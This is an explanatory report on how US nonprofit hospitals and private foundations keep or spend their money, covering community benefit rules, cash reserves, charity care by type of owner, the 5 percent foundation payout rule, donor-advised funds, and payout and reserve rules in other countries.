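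The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 69-545* (1969) explains the standard with two hypothetical hospitals. Hospital A, which qualifies for exemption, has independent civic leaders on its board. Its emergency room treats everyone, but otherwise it ordinarily admits only patients who can pay and refers the rest elsewhere. It usually runs a surplus, which it spends on things like expansion, equipment, debt and research. Hospital B, which does not qualify, is still controlled by the five doctors who used to own it. They keep most other doctors out, rent offices from the hospital cheaply and have ambulances take emergency cases elsewhere. The ruling therefore excludes a hospital run for its physicians, as in Pauly and Redisch's model, but accepts one that sends poor patients away once they are out of danger.

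Two of the six factors that the IRS counts in a hospital's favor are ways to use a surplus: improving facilities and patient care, and advancing training and research. A new wing for well-insured patients can therefore count as a community benefit. The community benefit standard sets no limit on how much surplus a hospital may save before spending it.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added four duties in section 501(r) of the tax code. A hospital must:

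- assess its community's health needs every three years
- have written policies on financial assistance and emergency care
- charge patients who qualify for assistance no more than it generally bills insured patients
- try to find out whether patients qualify before it takes extraordinary steps to collect a debt

A nonprofit hospital can lose its tax exemption if it has no written financial assistance policy, but it decides for itself who qualifies for help and how much they get. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025) concluded that neither hospitals nor the IRS can easily tell whether a hospital is doing enough to justify its exemption. The exemption was worth about $37.4 billion to nonprofit hospitals in 2021.

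### Days of cash on hand

Hospitals, lenders and rating agencies usually measure reserves in days of cash on hand, the number of days a hospital could pay its bills if no more money came in:

days of cash on hand = unrestricted cash and investments / [(annual operating expenses − depreciation) / 365]

The formula leaves out depreciation, an accounting charge for wear on buildings and equipment, because the hospital does not pay it to anyone.

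Suppose a hospital system has operating expenses of $2.1 billion a year, including $100 million of depreciation. It pays the other $2 billion in cash, or about $5.5 million a day. If it has $1.2 billion in unrestricted cash and investments, it has 219 days of cash on hand, or 0.6 years. That money would replace a tenth of its income for about six years. If its costs rise by 6 percent, it needs another $72 million to stay at 219 days. The median health organization in the study by Core and colleagues held about 88 days.

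### Profits, reserves and charity care from 2012 to 2019

Jenkins and Ho, in *Nonprofit Hospitals* (2023), asked whether hospitals that earn more also give more. They compared the 2012 and 2019 Medicare cost reports, the accounts that hospitals file with the government, of 2,219 nonprofit and 564 for-profit hospitals. "Profit" here means any excess of revenue over expenses. Healthcare Dive gives the averages for the nonprofits:

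| Average per nonprofit hospital | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $43.0 million | $58.6 million | +36% |
| Cash reserves | $133.3 million | $224.3 million | +68% |
| Charity care | $6.7 million | $6.4 million | −4% |

TechTarget reports that nonprofit hospitals whose profits grew more did not increase charity care significantly more than others. Raising charity care by half in 2019 would have cost the average hospital only $3.2 million, about 5 percent of its operating profit that year.

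If costs rose by 5 percent a year, a 68 percent increase in dollar reserves would be an increase of only about 20 percent in days of cash. If profits rose steadily, the extra $91 million was also only about a quarter of the average hospital's operating profit over those seven years. Hospitals presumably spent much of the rest on buildings, equipment and debt.

Charity care may have fallen because fewer patients needed it. The American Hospital Association objected that the study ignored the sharp drop in uninsured people after the Affordable Care Act. *Association of State Medicaid Expansion With Hospital Community Benefit Spending* supports part of this objection. When states expanded Medicaid, hospitals provided less charity care but lost more money on Medicaid patients, because the program paid less than their treatment cost. However, hospitals that gained financially overall did not necessarily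 spend more on their communities.

For-profit hospitals increased their charity care over the same period, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As nonprofit hospitals' cash reserves grew, charity care spending fell*. The difference may partly reflect location, because many for-profit hospitals are in Texas and Florida, which did not expand Medicaid and still have many uninsured patients.

### Charity care by type of owner

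Location also complicates the best-known comparison of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, by Ge Bai and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They used 2018 cost reports from 2,709 nonprofit, 930 for-profit and 1,024 government hospitals. The first row below comes from Becker's Hospital Review, *Despite tax breaks, nonprofit hospitals not matching charity care of for-profit counterparts*, and the second from Commins (2021), *Nonprofit Hospitals' Charity Care Falls Short of Favorable Tax Treatment*. The third comes from a later study of 2019 data, which Newswise summarizes in *Study Suggests Misalignment Between Tax Subsidies for Nonprofit Hospitals and the Community*.

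| | Nonprofit | For-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity care per $100 of expenses | $2.30 | $3.80 | $4.10 |
| Share of hospitals giving less than $1 per $100 | 36% | 43% | 54% |
| Unreimbursed Medicaid costs per $100 of expenses | $2.51 | $2.53 | not compared |

For-profit hospitals gave more charity care on average than nonprofit hospitals, yet a larger share of them gave almost none. The for-profits that gave a lot, perhaps because many uninsured patients lived nearby, must therefore have raised the average considerably.

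The Congressional Research Service describes another study that adjusted for size, location and whether a hospital taught medical students. The study found no significant overall difference in charity care between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Small nonprofits spent more of their budgets on charity care than small for-profits (3.1 percent against 1.8 percent), while large nonprofits spent less than large for-profits (2.6 percent against 3.7 percent). These results suggest that nonprofits give about as much charity care as similar for-profits, which is still a problem for nonprofits because for-profits do so without a tax exemption.

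The Lown Institute's *Hospital Fair Share Spending, 2026* (2026) compares what 3,037 nonprofit hospitals spent on their communities with the value of their tax exemptions, using the newest figures, for fiscal years ending in 2023. It found that 52 percent spent less than their exemptions were worth. These hospitals received $27.5 billion in tax exemptions and spent $12 billion on their communities, while the rest received $11.3 billion and spent $25.1 billion. Together, the hospitals spent about 96 percent of what they received, so the excess spending at some hospitals offset most of the shortfall at others.

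### The hospitals' case

Hospital groups complain that the Lown Institute leaves out hospitals' losses on Medicare and Medicaid patients (The Madison Focal, *Most Wisconsin nonprofit hospitals get more in tax breaks*, 2026). The choice of what to count greatly changes the result. One estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts nonprofit hospitals' community benefits at $94 billion in 2021, two and a half times the value of their tax exemption. Charity care made up only $15.7 billion of that, less than half the exemption's value. Unreimbursed Medicaid costs are the largest part, at 44 percent according to figures cited in *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals* (Bai, Zare and Hyman, 2022). These losses are real, but for-profit hospitals bear them at almost the same rate.

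The case that nonprofit hospitals differ from for-profits is stronger for the services they offer than for charity care. *The evolving role of nonprofit hospitals and health systems* notes that nonprofits are more likely to provide services that lose money, such as trauma and psychiatric care, and less likely to drop a service when it becomes less profitable. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that when hospitals were able to borrow less, patient deaths rose more at for-profits than at nonprofits. Comparisons of charity care don't measure either benefit.

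Hospitals also have little room for error. Their operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, was 1.3 percent in 2025, according to data from more than 1,300 hospitals in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital finances’ ‘new normal’* (2026). The invented system would make only about $27 million a year at that margin. KFF's *Most Nonprofit Hospitals and Health Systems Analyzed Had Adequate or Strong Days* found that about one in ten of those analyzed did not have adequate cash on hand in 2022. Hospitals that expect to lose income in the next few years have good reason to save now. The rating agency Fitch expects strong balance sheets to carry nonprofit hospitals through 2027, but warns that cuts to Medicaid and other payments threaten their gains after that (LaPointe, *Nonprofit hospitals’ stable margins to fade by 2028*, 2026).

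Jenkins and Ho accept that hospitals need reserves to maintain buildings, replace computer systems and earn good credit ratings, which make borrowing cheaper. But cheap borrowing also gives hospitals a reason to keep reserves they could spend. Suppose the invented system needs a $300 million building. If it pays in cash, its reserves fall from 219 days of cash to 164. If it borrows at 4 percent through tax-exempt bonds and earns 6 percent on the $300 million it keeps, it stays at 219 days and gains $6 million a year. Taxpayers bear part of the cost, because the bondholders pay no federal tax on their interest. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that tax-exempt borrowing, including such gains, was worth $9.4 billion to hospitals in 2022. An industry-sponsored estimate for the same year was $3.4 billion.

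### What hospitals cut after 2008

If reserves protect patients, hospitals should be able to lose some of their reserves without cutting care. Dranove and colleagues tested this using the crash of 2008. A quarter of hospitals outside larger systems lost at least 7.9 percent on their investments that year, while another quarter gained at least 0.5 percent. The size of the loss was largely unrelated to local unemployment or house prices, so the researchers could separate the effect of lost wealth from that of a local recession by comparing hospitals with large and small losses before and after the crash.

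The average hospital with large investment losses cut services that tend to lose money, but it did not raise its prices, spend less per patient or provide less uncompensated care (charity care plus unpaid bills). The study tracked three such services: trauma care, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment. An average investment loss reduced the share of these services that a hospital offered by 2 percentage points, or about six service closures per hundred hospitals. Profitable services such as heart surgery showed no clear change.

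Hospitals with national rankings or close ties to medical schools, which can bargain harder with insurers, seem to have raised prices instead. These hospitals made up less than a tenth of the sample, and this result, unlike the result for unprofitable services, is no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

Hospitals also did little to rebuild what they had lost. At the pace of recovery up to 2011, they would have needed nearly 35 years, though the estimate is so imprecise that eight years is also plausible. Brown and colleagues found that universities, by contrast, cut staff soon after a loss. The closures still matter, because money-losing services are among the main things the public gets in return for hospitals' tax exemption. Dranove and colleagues interpret the closures more favorably, since a hospital that cared only about profit would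 not have offered those services in the first place.

### Hoarding or ordinary business

The evidence fits ordinary business conduct under a weak legal standard better than hoarding. For-profit hospitals also built up cash between 2012 and 2019, and they saved the extra government money in Duggan's study. *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms* found that nonprofit hospitals put 10 to 28 cents of each additional dollar from their financial assets into buildings and equipment, much as shareholder-owned companies do, and that executive pay did not respond to the additional money. Nonprofit hospitals also did less to rebuild their funds after 2008 than they would have if they had been determined to protect them.

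In 2017, charity care equaled 30 percent of net income across all hospitals, but only 16 percent among the quarter of hospitals with the highest net income. Those hospitals could have afforded to provide more, but the community benefit standard did not require them to.

### States that set a minimum

Some states set their own requirements. Texas, according to a Congressional Research Service summary, requires 5 percent of net patient revenue to go to community benefits, including 4 percent to charity care. If the invented system had $2.1 billion in patient revenue, it would have to provide $84 million of charity care under this rule. At the average rate for nonprofits in Bai's 2018 data, it would provide about $48 million. The extra $36 million is more than its operating surplus but only 3 percent of its reserve. A rich system could easily meet a fixed percentage that might push a poor one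 into loss. One remedy would be to apply the minimum only to hospitals with enough profit to cover it.

Oregon instead sets a minimum for each nonprofit hospital or system's total spending on community benefits, based partly on what it spent in the past. The Oregon Health Authority reported in 2026 that nearly 80 percent met their minimums. Charity care was 1.5 percent of Oregon hospitals' operating expenses in 2024, up from 1.2 percent in 2023 but below the 2.0 percent of 2019, before the policy began. A hospital can meet its minimum through benefits other than charity care, so the policy may do little for patients who cannot pay.

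Congress has so far shown more interest in disclosure. In mid-2026 the House Ways and Means Committee passed a hospital reporting bill on party lines (Devitt, 2026, *Tax-exempt hospitals — 'hedge funds with hospital beds' — face more scrutiny under bill*). Another proposal, H.R. 3019, would require hospitals to spend at least the value of their tax exemptions on charity care, training, research and better facilities. Up to half of that could go to facilities.

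## The 5 percent rule for US foundations and donor-advised funds

Federal law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investments each year, mostly as grants, much as Texas and Oregon set minimums for what nonprofit hospitals must spend on their communities. Foundations face fewer outside checks than universities or hospitals because they have no customers and, once the founder has paid in the money, don't need to please donors. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman 2020) quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called a perpetual charitable foundation "answerable to nobody".

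### Why Congress required payouts

Before 1969 a foundation could lose its tax exemption if it let an "unreasonable" amount of income build up. In its report on the 1969 tax bill, the Senate Finance Committee explained why this rule had failed. A foundation that held land or growth stocks might have no income to accumulate, so it could comply with the rule without giving anything away. The donor got an immediate tax deduction, but in the committee's words, "charity may receive absolutely no current benefit". When income did build up, courts had to decide case by case whether the amount was unreasonable. Often the only penalty was loss of the exemption, which tended to be either ineffective or too harsh.

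The Treasury Department had proposed a minimum payout percentage in 1965, after studying about 1,300 foundations, including all those with at least $10 million. It thought well of most foundations but found serious abuses at a minority. Congress did not act until 1969, when public anger about tax loopholes led to hearings that went badly for foundations. As Fishman recounts, the *New York Times* had just reported that the Ford Foundation gave $131,000 to eight former aides of Robert F. Kennedy, the senator assassinated in 1968, in grants that Ford's president defended as educational. John D. Rockefeller III told the House committee that his giving had entitled him to pay no income tax since 1961, though he had chosen to pay some. The hearings led most directly to limits on foundations' political activity and their grants to individuals, while the payout requirement came from the Treasury's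 earlier and calmer advice.

### From 6 percent to 5

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required foundations to distribute their net income or 6 percent of their investments, whichever was more. According to *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule* (Salmon 2023), a defense of the present rule published by the donors' association Philanthropy Roundtable, the 6 percent was an estimate of what a foundation could spend each year forever. Policymakers assumed that investments would return 8 percent a year and inflation would take 2 percent. *The Foundation Payout Puzzle* (Deep and Frumkin 2001) found no systematic research behind the number and attributed it to political bargaining.

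The estimate soon looked far too high, because real returns were negative over the 1970s. The original law allowed the Treasury to adjust the rate as markets changed, but Congress fixed it at 5 percent in 1976, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2015).

Foundations still had to distribute all their net income if it came to more than 5 percent of their assets, which was a heavy burden when inflation was high. Suppose a foundation held $1 billion in bonds that paid 12 percent while prices rose by 10 percent a year. Most of the interest only made up for inflation, but the foundation had to give away all $120 million, less its expenses. In 1981 Congress dropped this requirement, so from 1982 the same foundation had to distribute only about $50 million.

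Salmon blames the 1969 payout rules for the closure of almost 5,000 grantmaking foundations by 1974, about 15 percent of the total. But the same act also imposed a new tax, more paperwork and a near-ban on business dealings between foundations and their donors, any of which could have led a small foundation to close. Foundations that close generally pass their money to other charities, so the closures probably caused some money to be given sooner.

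### What a $1 billion foundation must pay

The calculation starts with the average value of the foundation's investments over the year. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, the foundation must value its publicly traded securities every month. It leaves out anything it uses directly for charity, such as its offices or a museum's paintings, and subtracts any debt it took on to buy its investments. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* adds that the foundation may leave out 1.5 percent of the total as cash it needs for its ordinary business.

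The foundation then takes 5 percent of what remains and subtracts the tax it owes on its investment income. The table assumes investments that average $1 billion, no debt, and net investment income of $70 million.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average value of investments | $1,000 million |
| Minus cash allowance (1.5 percent) | −$15 million |
| Base for the calculation | $985 million |
| 5 percent of the base | $49.25 million |
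| Minus investment tax (1.39 percent of $70 million) | −$0.97 million |
| Required distribution | $48.28 million |

The required distribution is therefore about 4.8 percent of the year's average value. Salmon's worked example adds the tax to the requirement, but the statute subtracts it.

The foundation has until the end of the following year to pay, so it can meet its requirement for 2026 with grants it makes in December 2027. If it pays more than it owes, it can use the excess to reduce its requirement in the next five years. A foundation that gives away $60 million in a crisis can therefore give $11.7 million less than the usual minimum over those years.

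Grants to public charities count toward the requirement. So do reasonable administrative costs of charitable work, such as the salaries of staff who review applications, but not the cost of managing investments. A foundation can also count the price of a building it will use for charity. Loans made for a charitable purpose count too, but when a borrower repays one, the foundation must add the repayment to its requirement. A foundation may also set money aside for a major project and count it immediately, as long as it pays the money out within 60 months, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

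Grants to another private foundation generally do not count unless the recipient spends the money on charity by the end of its next tax year. The same is true of grants to any charity that the foundation or its insiders control. Without this restriction, two foundations could meet their requirements forever by sending each other the same money.

Foundations can count administrative costs toward the 5 percent. This has long been controversial because a family foundation can include the salaries it pays to the founder's relatives. The law professor Ray Madoff, whom Salmon quotes, considers this the most troubling part of the rule. In 1984 Congress limited how much of these costs foundations could count, but that limit is no longer in the law. A 2003 House bill would have excluded them altogether. That would discourage padded payrolls, but it would also penalize a foundation that pays experts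 to choose its grants carefully.

A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall. In the example, a foundation that had distributed nothing would owe $14.5 million. If it did not distribute the money within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it would owe another 100 percent, or $48.3 million. Together, the two taxes would exceed the required distribution, so a foundation gains nothing by withholding the money unless it expects the IRS not to notice.

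### Fifty years at 5 percent

A 5 percent payout does not shrink a foundation if its investments earn more than 5 percent after inflation. The table shows what happens to $100 over 50 years at a real return of 7 percent a year, with no new gifts. Each year, the foundation pays out the same percentage of the fund's value at the start of that year. All amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Payout rate (share of opening value) | Fund after 50 years | Total paid out |
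|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $2,946 | $0 |
| 5 percent | $269 | $423 |
| 6 percent | $164 | $387 |
| 7 percent | $100 | $350 |
| 10 percent | $22 | $261 |

Without a payout requirement, the fund could grow to more than 29 times its original size and never help anyone. With a 5 percent annual payout, it would give away more than four times the original gift and still almost triple in size.

A foundation that pays out 10 percent a year gives charities twice as much in the first year as one that pays out 5 percent, but by year 15 the 5 percent foundation is making larger annual grants, and by year 30 it has given more in total. These totals count a dollar granted in year 50 the same as a dollar granted today. A foundation that earns 7 percent does more good by waiting only if the value of an extra dollar of grants falls by less than about 6.5 percent a year.

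The results depend heavily on the return. A foundation that earned 3 percent a year after inflation and paid out 5 percent would shrink from $100 to about $36. Recent returns have been closer to 3 percent than to 7 percent. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that foundations' investments returned 7.2 percent a year over the five years to the end of 2025. It argues that returns substantially exceed payouts but does not subtract inflation, which was more than 4 percent a year over that period. A foundation with that return, a 5 percent payout and no new gifts would have lost purchasing power.

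Total foundation assets have grown anyway, from $1.46 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $1.68 trillion in 2025 (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* (Cohn, 2026) reports that they had reached nearly $2 trillion by June 2026. Strong markets and new gifts each account for some of this growth. Contributions and grants made up about two-thirds of foundations' revenue in 2022 (IRS, *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022*, 2026).

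### How closely foundations keep to the minimum

Deep and Frumkin examined 25 years of payouts and found that most foundations gave the minimum each year. They concluded that foundations had come to treat the legal minimum as a maximum. Recent surveys show a similar pattern. *Foundation giving is up* (Sato, 2026) reports the payout rates of 288 independent foundations for fiscal 2025, as a share of average investment assets. The survey leaves out foundations that plan to close.

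| Payout rate | Foundations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 30 | 10 percent |
| 5 to 5.4 percent | 142 | 49 percent |
| 5.5 to 6.9 percent | 50 | 17 percent |
| 7 to 9.9 percent | 33 | 11 percent |
| 10 percent or more | 33 | 11 percent |

The median payout rate has been 5 percent for five years. One foundation told the researchers that it had "sort of backed into" its rate by working out what the tax form required, rather than choosing it strategically. Only 8 percent of the foundations invited to the wider survey responded, and generous foundations may be more likely to answer, so foundations as a whole could cluster even more tightly around 5 percent.

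Collins and colleagues found a median payout of 5.1 percent in 2024 among the 144 foundations with endowments of more than $1 billion. They work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group that campaigns for higher payouts, but their median is close to Sato's. Twenty-three of the foundations paid out at least 10 percent. If the other 121 had paid out 10 percent, they would have distributed another $23.4 billion that year.

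The IRS found a higher median payout rate, 5.71 percent, for 2022. This may be partly because foundations have an extra year to pay. During 2022 many were still distributing amounts based on the high market values of 2021, while falling markets reduced the assets by which the IRS divided those payments. The IRS data also cover many small foundations. Foundations with at least $100 million in assets filed only 1.5 percent of the returns but held 68 percent of the assets.

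The extra year can also make a law-abiding foundation look stingy when its assets are growing. Suppose a foundation's investments average $100 million one year and $150 million the next. If it pays out the first year's $5 million in the second year, its payout rate that year is only 3.3 percent. The Lilly Endowment is probably the most striking example. According to Collins and colleagues, it paid out 3 percent in 2024, and its assets had more than doubled since 2022 because new weight-loss drugs were popular. They attribute low payouts to weak enforcement and "clever accounting", but a low rate in one year does not show that a foundation broke the law. Foundations can also need time to find good uses for the money. Inside Philanthropy's *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* notes that a foundation whose assets suddenly grow must either give much more to the same charities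 or find and check new ones.

Salmon uses averages to argue that foundations are more generous than critics claim. One study of more than 12,000 foundations found an average payout of 7.25 percent between 2006 and 2010, and another source puts the usual range at 7 to 9 percent. These averages are consistent with the lower medians. If nine foundations pay 5 percent and one pays 25 percent, the average is 7 percent even though nine of the ten pay the minimum. In Sato's surveys, the average ranged from 6.7 to 7.5 percent while the median stayed at 5. The 7 to 9 percent range is also based on grants divided by average assets over three years, which can raise the rate when markets are rising.

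Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* calculates payout rates by dividing all spending, including investment costs that the IRS excludes, by the portfolio's value at the start of the year. A foundation could therefore correctly report one payout rate to the IRS and a noticeably different one to its investment adviser.

Deep and Frumkin argue that the minimum has held foundation giving down. The clustering of payouts near 5 percent shows that foundations take notice of the minimum, but it doesn't show how much they would give without it. Universities face no minimum, and in 2024 they paid out an average of 4.8 percent of their endowments' value at the start of the year. Without the rule, foundations might also have settled near 5 percent, or a few cautious ones might have paid much less.

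### Perpetual foundations and spending down

In 1969 the Senate Finance Committee proposed that, in addition to meeting a minimum payout, a private foundation should lose its tax exemption after 40 years unless it had given away its assets, become a public charity or started running charitable programs itself. The committee reasoned that a foundation justified paying little or no tax on its income by spending that income on charity, but that the donor had also deducted the original gift, so the gift itself should eventually go to charity. The full Senate rejected the limit. If it had passed, the 40 years would have started in January 1970 for existing foundations, and large ones such as Ford and Rockefeller would have had to meet one of the conditions by 2010 or lose their exemptions.

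A 40-year limit would not have required a large increase in grants. At a 7 percent real return, a foundation that starts with $100 can pay about $7.50 a year after inflation for 40 years, or $300 in total, before it runs out of money. A foundation that pays 5 percent of its fund each year gives away about $302 over the same period and still holds $221. At a 4 percent real return, the foundation that closes can give away about $202, while the one that pays 5 percent gives away $166 and has $67 left.

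Deep and Frumkin set out five arguments for higher payouts and five for staying near the minimum. The best argument for spending faster is that some problems get much harder to solve if donors wait. Deep and Frumkin describe how Irene Diamond spent most of a large foundation's assets over ten years on AIDS research. The money paid for a new laboratory led by David Ho, whose work they credit with an important role in developing a new class of AIDS drugs. A perpetual foundation that saved the money until the 2020s would have had more to spend, but many patients would have died in the meantime, and the disease would have spread further.

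A second argument is that philanthropy can last even if individual foundations do not. New fortunes create new foundations, so a foundation that closes today does not leave later generations without donors. By 2001, the Gates and Packard foundations already held almost a tenth of all foundation assets. Closing can also protect the founder's intentions. The John M. Olin Foundation chose to spend all its money while people who had known its conservative founder were still in charge, which avoided the drift away from donors' politics that Glaeser observed.

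Foundations that want to last can reply that nobody in 1970 could have planned for AIDS. A foundation with a broad purpose and money in reserve can respond quickly to a new problem, whereas new donors may take years to organize. Charities can also struggle to use a sudden increase in grants well. And spending heavily before a crash can do lasting damage. The Ford Foundation's assets fell sharply in the 1970s, when it spent heavily while the stock market was weak.

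Other arguments mainly concern the interests of foundations and their executives, and don't help to decide when a grant would do the most good. Deep and Frumkin note that paying 5 percent is the safest choice for an executive's career because other foundations do the same. They also suggest that higher payouts would protect foundations from criticism.

The best payout therefore depends on the problem. There is a strong case for funding research on a spreading disease quickly, while a foundation that preserves a historic garden has good reason to last. A single minimum can't account for this difference, but it limits how long foundations can postpone giving. Foundations can also choose to pay out more than the minimum. The MacArthur Foundation pledged in 2025 to pay out at least 6 percent for two years in response to federal cuts. *Gilded Giving 2026*, a talk by DeVaan (2026) about the Institute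 for Policy Studies report, lists four foundations that have decided to spend all or much of their money, including the Stupski and Marguerite Casey foundations.

Congress shows little sign of requiring higher payouts soon. Craig Kennedy predicted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy that lawmakers would move closer to an increase in 2026 but not settle the matter. He rejects the argument that foundations paying out 6 percent could not keep up with inflation. They clearly could with a 7 percent real return, but at the returns of the past five years, even a 5 percent payout was too high to preserve a fund's value. The Institute for Policy Studies, which wants higher payouts, finds it hard to imagine such a law passing soon.

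### The tax on investment income

Foundations also pay a small tax on their investment income. Congress introduced this tax in 1969 to cover the cost of supervising foundations. The House first proposed a rate of 7.5 percent. The Senate Finance Committee wanted an annual fee of 0.2 percent of a foundation's assets instead, because it worried that a tax on income would look like the first step toward ending the tax exemption. Congress settled on 4 percent of income and cut this to 2 percent in 1978.

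For many years, foundations could reduce the excise tax on their investment income from 2 percent to 1 percent by increasing their payouts. The test compared a foundation's payout with its own recent average, so one generous year made the lower rate harder to get in later years, which weakened the incentive. Congress replaced both rates with a flat 1.39 percent starting in 2020.

In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on large foundations' investment income to 2.78 percent for those with at least $50 million in assets, 5 percent for those with at least $250 million, and 10 percent for those with at least $5 billion. The Senate dropped the increase, and the rate in the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income* is still 1.39 percent in 2026. Cohn reports that the Trump administration is considering new taxes on foundations.

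A higher tax would not necessarily make foundations part with more money. The foundation in the example would have paid $3.5 million under the House bill instead of $0.97 million. But foundations subtract the tax from their required distributions, so the amount it had to distribute would have fallen by the difference, about $2.5 million. If it distributed only the minimum, the extra tax would have come entirely out of money for charities. Congress could prevent this by no longer letting foundations subtract the tax.

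### From a foundation to a donor-advised fund

A donor-advised fund (DAF), in which a donor deducts a gift now and recommends grants later, offers many of the advantages of a foundation without the 5 percent requirement. The sponsor that holds the account may be a community foundation or a charity set up by an investment company such as Fidelity or Vanguard. The sponsor legally owns the money and can refuse the donor's recommendations, but it normally follows them.

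A foundation can count a payment to a DAF as a distribution because the DAF's sponsor is a public charity. If the $1 billion foundation puts $10 million into a DAF in December, it immediately meets about a fifth of its annual requirement. Its directors can then advise the sponsor on where the money should go. They may recommend a grant to a food bank the next week or leave the money invested for decades. At a 7 percent real return, it would grow to almost $20 million in ten years, and none of it would have reached a working charity.

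If the foundation had given the $10 million to another private foundation, it could have counted the grant only if the recipient spent the money by the end of its next tax year. The law has no such deadline for a DAF. Madoff argues that this is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the payout rule, which is to get money to charities sooner.

A foundation may have a good reason to use a DAF, such as joining other donors in a common project. It may also want to hide a controversial grant, because its public tax return lists the payment to the sponsor but not the charity that eventually receives the money. Salmon describes transfers from foundations to DAFs as rare. If so, stopping them would not greatly increase the money charities receive, but it would also have little effect on most foundations.

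### How much donor-advised funds pay out

Collins and colleagues examined four of the largest sponsors: Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable, National Philanthropic Trust and DAFgiving360, formerly Schwab Charitable. In 2025 they held an average of $6.84 for every dollar they granted that year, a payout rate of about 14.6 percent of assets. The rate was 11.5 percent at National Philanthropic Trust and 18.8 percent at DAFgiving360.

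Collins and colleagues present these figures as evidence that donors are stashing money away, and note that the four sponsors' assets have grown about 64 percent faster than their grants since 2017. Yet even the lowest of these rates is more than twice the median for large foundations. At a payout of 14.6 percent and an investment return of 7 percent, a sponsor's assets would fall by half in about nine years if nobody added money. The assets have grown mainly because donors keep contributing. Parts of the 2025 tax law might limit donors' deductions, and some donors contributed record amounts before those parts took effect.

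Payout rates for DAFs also depend on which assets the grants are divided by. The choice matters more for DAFs than for most foundations because they receive so much new money each year. Suppose a sponsor starts the year with $100 million, receives $40 million in contributions, earns $10 million and grants $20 million. Its payout rate is 20 percent if the grants are divided by starting assets, but about 15 percent if they are divided by the $130 million it has at the end of the year.

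| Grants divided by | Payout rate |
|---|---|
| Opening assets ($100 million) | 20.0 percent |
| Closing assets ($130 million) | 15.4 percent |
| Opening assets plus contributions ($140 million) | 14.3 percent |

The first calculation includes grants made from the year's new contributions but leaves those contributions out of the denominator, so it overstates how quickly money moves through the funds. The third is probably the fairest for a fast-growing sponsor, though it treats money that arrived in December as if it had been available to grant all year. Grants from one sponsor to another can inflate all three rates, because they count as payouts even though the money stays in a DAF.

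A sponsor's overall rate can also hide inactive accounts. For example, a sponsor might have 100 accounts of $1 million each, where 20 donors each grant 60 percent of their money, 50 each grant 6 percent, and 30 grant nothing. The sponsor would pay out $15 million, or 15 percent of its assets, but the median account would pay out only 6 percent. Sponsors' tax returns give only combined totals, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate for each account unless the sponsor shares its records. The IRS can, however, check each private foundation separately.

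Sponsors' main defense is that their funds pay out much more than 5 percent without any legal requirement. They also point out that donors cannot take the money back, and that a donor who contributes in a good year can keep supporting charities through a bad one. A donor whose account makes no grants in a given year may be saving for a large gift. These points justify some delay, but they do not explain why an account should stay inactive indefinitely. Some sponsors have their own policies for inactive accounts, which shows that a deadline is practical.

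Sponsors may also have a financial reason to let donors delay grants. They commonly charge fees based on the value of an account, and an affiliated investment company may earn more by managing the money. The donor has already received the tax deduction and loses nothing by waiting. The charities that might eventually receive the money have no right to demand it and often do not know that the account exists.

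### Proposals for a deadline

In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which would have stopped foundations from counting payments to DAFs toward their 5 percent payout requirement. Congress did not pass it. In November 2023 the Treasury proposed regulations that mainly defined which accounts are DAFs and which payments from them would be taxed, but did not set a minimum payout. The Institute for Policy Studies describes strong opposition to the regulations in Congress. In 2026 DAFs still had no payout requirement, and foundations could count transfers to DAFs toward their own.

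A minimum for DAFs would do little if it applied to each sponsor's total. All four sponsors that Collins and colleagues examined would easily meet a 5 percent requirement, even if many of their accounts were inactive. A 5 percent minimum for each account would force the 30 inactive donors in the example to start making grants, but they could then settle at the minimum, as most foundations have. A deadline for spending each contribution would prevent that, but sponsors would have to keep more records, and donors saving for something large would have less freedom. For money that comes from foundations, Congress could apply the deadline it already sets for grants between foundations, which gives the recipient until the end of its next tax year.

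## Payout and reserve rules in other countries

The US 5 percent payout rule covers private foundations but not universities, hospitals or donor-advised funds. Canada sets a minimum payout for almost every registered charity with substantial investments, and Australia sets one for funds that make grants to charities. Germany, India and Japan limit how much income a charity may keep. England and Wales let trustees decide how much to keep but require them to explain their decision. The table shows the rules in late 2026.

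| | Base | Minimum or deadline | Main exemptions | Sanction | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Property not used for charitable work or administration | 3.5% a year up to C$1 million, 5% above that | Foundations with up to C$25,000 of such property, other charities with up to C$100,000 | Loss of charitable status | Canada Revenue Agency |
| Australia | Net assets of giving funds | 4% a year (public funds) or 5% (private funds); 6% planned for both | New public funds, for four years | Penalties | Australian Taxation Office |
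| Germany | Income, including gifts | End of the second year after receipt | Organizations with income up to €100,000 a year; permitted reserves | Order to spend; possible loss of tax exemption | Local tax offices |
| England and Wales | Income | A reasonable time | Reserves that trustees can justify | No set penalty | Charity Commission |
| Japan | Surpluses, and assets with no specified use | Surpluses must balance out over five years; such assets may not exceed about one year's spending | Funds for future projects | Orders; loss of public-interest status | Cabinet Office or prefecture |
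| India | Income | 85% in the same year | Savings for a stated purpose, for up to five years | Income tax | Income Tax Department |

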